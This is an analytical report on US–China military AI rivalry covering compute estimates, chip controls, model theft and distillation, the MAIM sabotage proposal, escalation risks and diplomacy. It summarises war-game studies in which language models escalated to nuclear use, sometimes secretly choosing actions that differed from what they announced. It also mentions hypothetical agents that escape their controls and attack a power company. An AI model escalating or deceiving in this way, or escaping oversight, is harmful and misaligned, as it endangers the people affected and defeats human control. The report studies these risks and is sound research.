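In many of the safety models, the race ends when someone wins. Arbel and Tokson object that military AI has no such endpoint. The Moon landing gave the space race one, but a better targeting program is followed by work on the next. Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when there is no last round, because each side can still punish cheating later.

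Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads shrink as knowledge spreads to rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. A leader that advances faster may therefore speed up its rival too. They accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

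Their argument is weakest on the question of AI improving AI. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to stop one country from getting far ahead. But AI already helps build its successors, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed in September 2026, and even a lead of a few months could matter more if progress sped up. The finish-line models would then fit better, although a country would still have to turn its software lead into weapons before that lead could win a war.

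The single-prize assumption also fits ordinary military AI poorly. One country may have better drones and another better software for finding submarines, and each can copy some of the other's successes. Abraham and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the second country to reach AGI a benefit of its own. A state has less reason to risk everything to be first when each prize is smaller.

Most models also treat each state as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to accept its contract terms. Companies may also race for reasons of their own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to AGI once the market is large enough, even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. When more firms share the same total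 resources, they spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. If the model carries over to military work, having several competing suppliers, as the Pentagon wants, would shift spending from safety to speed.

The race also involves more than two countries. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore work only if each could control its own companies and other countries were too far behind to take advantage. These conditions are more likely to hold for frontier models, which need huge amounts of compute, than for small drones.

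### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that military AI is a security dilemma but not, strictly speaking, an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, he writes, not a weapon like a missile. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries of similar strength raise their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Military budgets normally grow 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, which was far too little to meet this definition.

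Scharre's spending figure is out of date, since the Pentagon's request for drones and counter-drone defences tripled between 2026 and 2027, though Congress may not grant much of that increase. Wallace's test also applies to a country's whole military budget, and both rivals have to meet it. China's published AI contracts are small, and the size of its secret ones is unknown. The available figures therefore can't show that the United States and China are in an arms race by Wallace's definition, but Scharre's argument from spending is weaker than it was in 2021.

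Better statistics might not settle the matter. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that AI can be measured in so many ways that carefully chosen figures can support almost any story. It also describes AI as a profit-driven business whose leading companies don't build weapons, though this objection is weaker now that several of them supply the Pentagon with models. Still, money that companies would have spent anyway to serve civilian customers is poor evidence of an arms race, because Wallace's definition excludes growth driven by domestic forces.

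The reply to Scharre is that fear of falling behind is enough to cause the harm, however much states spend. Armstrong's model doesn't include spending, so even two teams with small budgets would cut corners on safety if they disliked each other and believed the race was close. Scharre largely agrees, warning of a "race to the bottom" on safety and of a competition in speed that could push people out of decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals gave full control to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly.

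Germany faced a similar choice before it introduced poison gas in the First World War. According to Scharre, it acted partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides ended up with gas, which increased their soldiers' suffering and gave neither a significant advantage.

Scharre advises governments not to use the word "race" because it may add to the fear. He wants them to spend visibly on testing their AI instead, which would make their own weapons safer and give rivals some evidence that they are not cutting corners.

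## Who is ahead, and how rivals try to slow each other

Being ahead in military AI can mean having better models, having more compute, using AI more widely in the armed forces, or getting more help from it in battle. The United States leads China in models and compute. There are some American figures on military use and effect in battle, but almost no Chinese ones to compare them with.

### The best models

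American companies have the best models, but estimates of their lead vary. The writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at "several months or more". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the performance gap has shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford researchers quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

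These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a small gap in test scores can mean a long gap in time. Suppose the best American model scores 95% on a test and the best Chinese one scores 92%. If American models reached 92% eight months ago, China is three points behind in score and eight months behind in time. Scores also bunch together as models approach full marks, so the gap in points shrinks even when the gap in time does not. Such comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released.

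The lead may be shorter for soldiers than for the companies, because an American unit could lose most of a six-month lead waiting for security approval. Nobody has published how long the Chinese military takes to install a new model.

### Compute

Compute is easier to estimate because large data centres are visible from space. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building, because a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing, and three of them appeared to be running.

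Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled those three buildings. Their estimate was about 113,000 chips, which together match the performance of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Their range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

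Comparing single sites may not reflect whole countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compare national totals, and Epoch AI has also compared the output of the leading chip designers.

| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres (56 gigawatts against more than 24) | About 2 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
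| National AI compute | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| National AI compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute in the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |

The lowest ratio understates the American lead in AI because it includes data centres that run online shops and video sites, and because Chinese AI chips do less work with the same power. The highest overstates it because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also uses Nvidia chips. A national lead of seven or nine to one is the most useful estimate, though rough. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules on identifying cloud customers before it can know how China uses its compute.

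### Military use and effect in battle

The Pentagon has counted more than 100,000 people using Maven and more than 1.3 million using its chatbot website. China has published no similar figures, so outsiders can't tell which country has spread AI more widely through its forces.

There is no public measure of AI's effect in battle for either country. American figures from the war with Iran cover speed but not accuracy. Success there would also be a poor guide to a war with China, which could do far more than Iran to jam American data links and attack the satellites they rely on.

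### Does it matter who gets there first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change many industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he points out that Germany led much of late nineteenth-century science, but the United States became the leading industrial power. He credits America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. The process took decades, so a head start of a few months would have made little difference.

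Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the idea to armed forces. They argue that electricity changed war slowly and mostly helped countries whose civilian economies had already adopted it. If AI follows the same path, an army with a decent model, good data and trained users in every battalion should beat one with the world's best model in a single headquarters.

Chinese policy fits this argument fairly well. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are interested in goals other than the frontier because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, is enthusiastic about China's progress with AI in robots and factories. But Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

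Spreading AI also takes compute, because serving each user and running each agent requires chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's advantage lay in its total compute, even if Chinese models drew level. Parrack estimated that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China if their models were equally good. Ding's argument therefore doesn't clearly favour China.

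Those who think a short lead could be decisive expect AI to speed up AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If the American laboratory started six months ahead, after a year it would have made 1.9 years of progress at the Chinese laboratory's pace, and its lead would have grown to 1.4 years. The lead would keep growing if each new model sped up research further.

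Parrack concludes that if compute is the real American advantage, the United States has room to slow its most advanced research and spend more on safety and security, because it could still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips. He adds that the lead is of little use if China can steal it.

The disagreement is about how quickly a better model becomes military power. A better program for controlling drones is no use without drones, radios and trained crews, so Ding's argument fits most of what armed forces do. Cyber operations are the clearest exception, because a model that finds a flaw in an enemy's network could be useful the day it is finished, and a lead of a few months might give a country enough time to do serious damage.

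### What the chip controls restrict

The United States has tried since October 2022 to limit the compute available to China. It requires licences for three kinds of goods:

- advanced AI chips
- high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data
- the machines that make advanced chips.

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence since October 2023, when the office tightened its rules to close loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the change.

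American policy then changed direction several times:

- **January 2025:** President Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences for advanced chips.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
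- **December 2025:** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts.
- **January 2026:** The export office stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, and began to judge each application separately, under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
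- **May 2026:** The office confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- **November 2026:** Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and the government restricted remote access to chips abroad.

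The January rule limited the total processing power of the chips a seller could send to China to half that of the chips it shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sellers also had to confirm that the chips would not go to military or intelligence users, though they can check who receives a chip far more easily than how it is used a year later.

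### Renting chips abroad, and smuggling them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could still train a model on them by renting them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. A new US rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, enough for serious research but far too few to train a frontier model quickly.

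The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

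The export office's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the office to issue it. Press releases don't usually include this kind of detail, and it may be a response to complaints that the Commerce Department had enforced the earlier rules laxly, which Stepansky (2026) mentions in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

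Smuggling has considerably weakened the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is over five times the power of the four buildings at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's. Nvidia promised to make some cloud providers verify who was using its chips and where. Days later, on 3 December, senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

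### Do the controls slow China or spur it on?

The best evidence that the controls slow China is its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them will use slower memory that China can make in large amounts. About a third will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the total computing power of the chips it makes could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

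The ban on selling China the best chipmaking machines also holds China back. Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. The chip shortage is affecting Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations by January 2026.

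Evidence also suggests that the controls encourage substitutes. Huawei is on course to nearly double its production in a year, partly because its Chinese customers can't freely buy from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway.

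The two effects can coexist, and for now the delay looks larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 processes data about as fast as an H100, so on Epoch AI's figures those chips would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Selling them might have slowed Huawei's growth, but it would also have given China the compute that the controls were meant to deny it.

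Export controls work best against projects that need tens of thousands of chips, such as training frontier models or running huge numbers of agents. They do much less to restrict the weapons China could use in the near future. A drone's vision model needs only one small processor, and a Chinese military laboratory asked for only 16 H100 chips in 2025.

### Stealing a model and copying one

A country that can't train a frontier model might steal one by copying its weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in a little over two hours. A company can guard against this by limiting how fast data leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the company's security staff time to notice.

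Such limits don't stop an employee with the right access, or a spy who takes the methods behind a model instead. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms. Parrack, citing RAND research from 2024, writes that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state and would probably need the government's help. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered agencies to offer that help. But the November export rule also removed the category covering model weights, which Biden's officials had created to require licences for sending the most advanced ones abroad.

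Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers, is cheaper than theft and needs no break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts would look like those of ordinary customers. China's government rejects such accusations.

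Suppliers can respond by checking customers' identities, looking for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions, and hiding the model's reasoning so that a copier sees only the final answer. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers. The measures may be having some effect, since Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

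Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because a copier must wait for someone else to build the original. Theft is more serious because the thief gets the whole model at once, can remove its safeguards and can continue training it. But China would have to run a stolen model on its own smaller stock of chips, so the United States would keep its compute lead.

### Threatening sabotage

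Countries use export controls and security against theft to keep a rival behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what a country that is already behind might do. It proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

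The argument runs as follows:

1. A state starts a project that could give it a decisive advantage, most plausibly by having AI systems improve AI with little human help.
2. A rival's spies find out.
3. The rival concludes that its own survival is at risk, whether the project succeeds and its owner dominates everyone else or the AI escapes control.
4. The rival sabotages the project. It could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's power or cooling through computer networks and, if nothing else works, bomb it.
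5. The first state expects all this and so doesn't begin, or agrees to limits that its rivals can check.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the world fairly well, because data centres are hard to defend and AI companies are easy to spy on. They want states to stabilise the arrangement by stating what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary business.

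*Superintelligence Strategy* compares mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In both cases, a state holds back because it can't protect itself from its rival's response. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before it succeeds. Because the targeted state would lose a data centre instead of its cities, the threat is easier to believe, but its rival is also more tempted to carry it out.

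The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme may be a closer comparison. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise delay it by only months, particularly if the developer kept copies of the weights elsewhere.

Critics doubt that a state could detect a dangerous project in time. In the Horinger study, Cottier and Bye could estimate a site's compute from satellite images to within a factor of about four, but they could not tell whether its chips were serving customers or training a new model. A breakthrough in method might not be visible from outside at all. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the most advanced projects employ thousands of people and are easy to infiltrate. This is convincing for the large American companies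 as they are now, but less so for a secret state project. It would also become less convincing if the companies secured themselves against theft, as Parrack recommends, because better protection against spies would make an attempt at dominance harder to detect.

Another problem is where to set the threshold. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI's share of AI research rises gradually, and no particular percentage amounts to a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending the proposal later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states can agree to treat largely automated AI research as the line, and that deterrence has often worked without precise lines. Deterrence without a precise line may work when both sides want to stay well clear of the line, but it is harder to rely on when companies are moving towards it for commercial reasons, as several now are.

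The most serious objection is that the target of a strike might read it as the start of a war, especially if the same data centre also served its armed forces. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to hide their data centres underground or hurry to finish before anyone attacked. Proponents reply that refusing to discuss the threat won't remove it, and that a known ladder of responses is safer than improvising in a crisis. They are right that the temptation exists whatever governments call it, but it is stronger for China. The United States has more compute to lose and keeps much of it in a few enormous sites, while China is behind and has fewer comparable targets to expose in return.

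## Escalation risks and the limits rivals have accepted

Rivalry in AI could start a war, or make one much worse, without any government intending it, because armed forces in a hurry may rely on software they don't understand. For years governments have discussed limits to reduce this danger, but the most powerful states have accepted very few.

### How haste could lead to disaster

The simplest way to cause a disaster is to field a system before testing it properly. Rare failures are the hardest to find. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a mistake. If engineers replace the software every month, testers must complete about 100 attempts a day without a mistake, then start again with the new version. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy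 will look for conditions that the tests didn't cover.

Operators can also trust a machine too readily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had wrongly identified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew had only seconds to overrule it. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software.

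Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to officers. But the pattern suggests that armed forces that give a million people a chatbot and a short course could lead them to trust it too much.

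Machines can also react to each other faster than people can intervene. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before most of the loss reversed. A five-second pause in trading on one futures market helped stop the fall. If two countries' cyber-defence programs each answered an intrusion within two seconds, they could make 30 moves in a minute, before a minister could make a phone call. Nobody has the authority to impose a pause on both sides in a war, as an exchange can on all its traders.

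Uncrewed systems can make it easier for leaders to accept a loss without escalating, provided that leaders are still making the decisions. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, partly because the drone had no crew and the strike would have killed people.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

All of these dangers are worse with nuclear weapons, because a mistake could kill millions of people. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. After officers have checked the warning, a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive.

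False alarms have already happened. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

Even a very good warning system can mislead, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Even if it never misses a real attack, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than true. Officers who remember only that the system is right 99.99% of the time would wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

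AI makes this problem harder in one respect. No country has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on, so engineers would have to use simulations based partly on guesses about what an attack looks like. But a program that compares satellite and ground radar data could catch some false alarms sooner and give leaders more time, if officers treat it as a second opinion.

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Such a promise would rule out a program that launches missiles by itself, but not software that interprets the radar, estimates the enemy's intentions and drafts the president's options. A person could therefore make the final decision based almost entirely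 on the software's output.

### What happened when researchers put models in a crisis

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested what advice language models would give by having copies of a model run eight imaginary countries, which could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. These models are now far out of date, but the study established the method that others have built on.

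In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made the contest longer and more realistic. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action had been replaced.

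Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. The table shows the share of those 14 plays in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

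GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser, though still extreme, nuclear action to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. Since the table counts accidents, its rates of tactical nuclear use may include some too.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games and lost every game against other models. With one, it used them in all eight games and won three-quarters of those against other models. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features.

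After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, gave up some realism to test models on more questions. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions, then asked eight models each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

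The models' inconsistency is more worrying than the averages. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24% of them. A general who asked the same question twice could therefore get opposite advice. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real strategy, since countries' nuclear doctrines differ.

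Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models choose the last move in a game against a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. They report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

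### What simulations can show about governments

These experiments are good evidence that a language model's advice can depend on a deadline, a country's name or chance. An armed force that uses such a model in planning should at least ask it the same question many times and in different ways.

The experiments are poor evidence about how likely governments are to start a nuclear war. Real leaders have repeatedly backed down in crises, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. They have families at risk, and their allies and advisers may refuse to go along, whereas the models had nothing at stake. Payne's instructions also gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability, which may have encouraged some of the bluster. Every game ended with a winner, so compromise had less value than it would in a real crisis.

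Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players in the same scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the aggression comes from the models and how much from the game. An earlier study, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne summarises its finding as models being "significantly more aggressive than human participants".

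Multiple-choice questions can also make a model look more rigid than it is. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options in a small sample of questions, and the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is how most real agreements begin.

### Declarations and summits

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The promises resemble NATO's principles, and most NATO members joined. By the end of 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Its first version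 called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out.

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts. It was the first time the two countries had jointly accepted a limit on military AI. The commitment isn't a treaty, and neither leader explained what counts as control. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, but a later leader who abandoned the commitment would have to explain why.

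A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has lost the support of the great powers.

| Summit | States that endorsed its main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

None of these texts is binding, and the organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits. Fewer governments signed over time, perhaps partly because the texts became more specific. The Hague text was a general call for responsible use, the Seoul text called for human control over nuclear decisions, and the A Coruña text set out 20 principles. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but fearing to restrict themselves more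 than their adversaries. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed anyway. Ukraine did so even while fighting a war with these weapons, although a text without penalties gave it little to lose.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The only negotiations that might produce binding law take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members ban or restrict particular weapons through added protocols. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

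The latest attempt to limit autonomous weapons came at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the campaign for a binding protocol. The advocacy group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

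Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker overnight. On Friday, delegates were discussing a protocol. By 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but his account of the outcome matches JURIST's.

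The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will decide whether it is binding only after the draft is finished. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward", which is fair because the group now has a text to write and a deadline. But the mandate does not limit any weapon today, and the United States and Russia can each block a binding result in 2028.

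China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it counts a weapon as unacceptable only if nobody can stop it once it has started and it can learn and expand its own abilities. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban based on that definition and keep everything it is building.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those efforts quickly produced strong bans, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers might still stigmatize them, but it would bind the countries least likely to build them in large numbers.

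### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg calls this the first dialogue of its kind in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), although Biden's officials had held one round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

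Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official list of results, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, but called the subject Super Intelligence rather than AI.

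An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents escaped their controls and broke into a Chinese power company. Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. Beijing would still have to answer and believe the message. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A telephone line is also too slow to stop an exchange of attacks that lasts a minute, though it might help prevent the next one.

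The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying it had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). No results had been published by early December.

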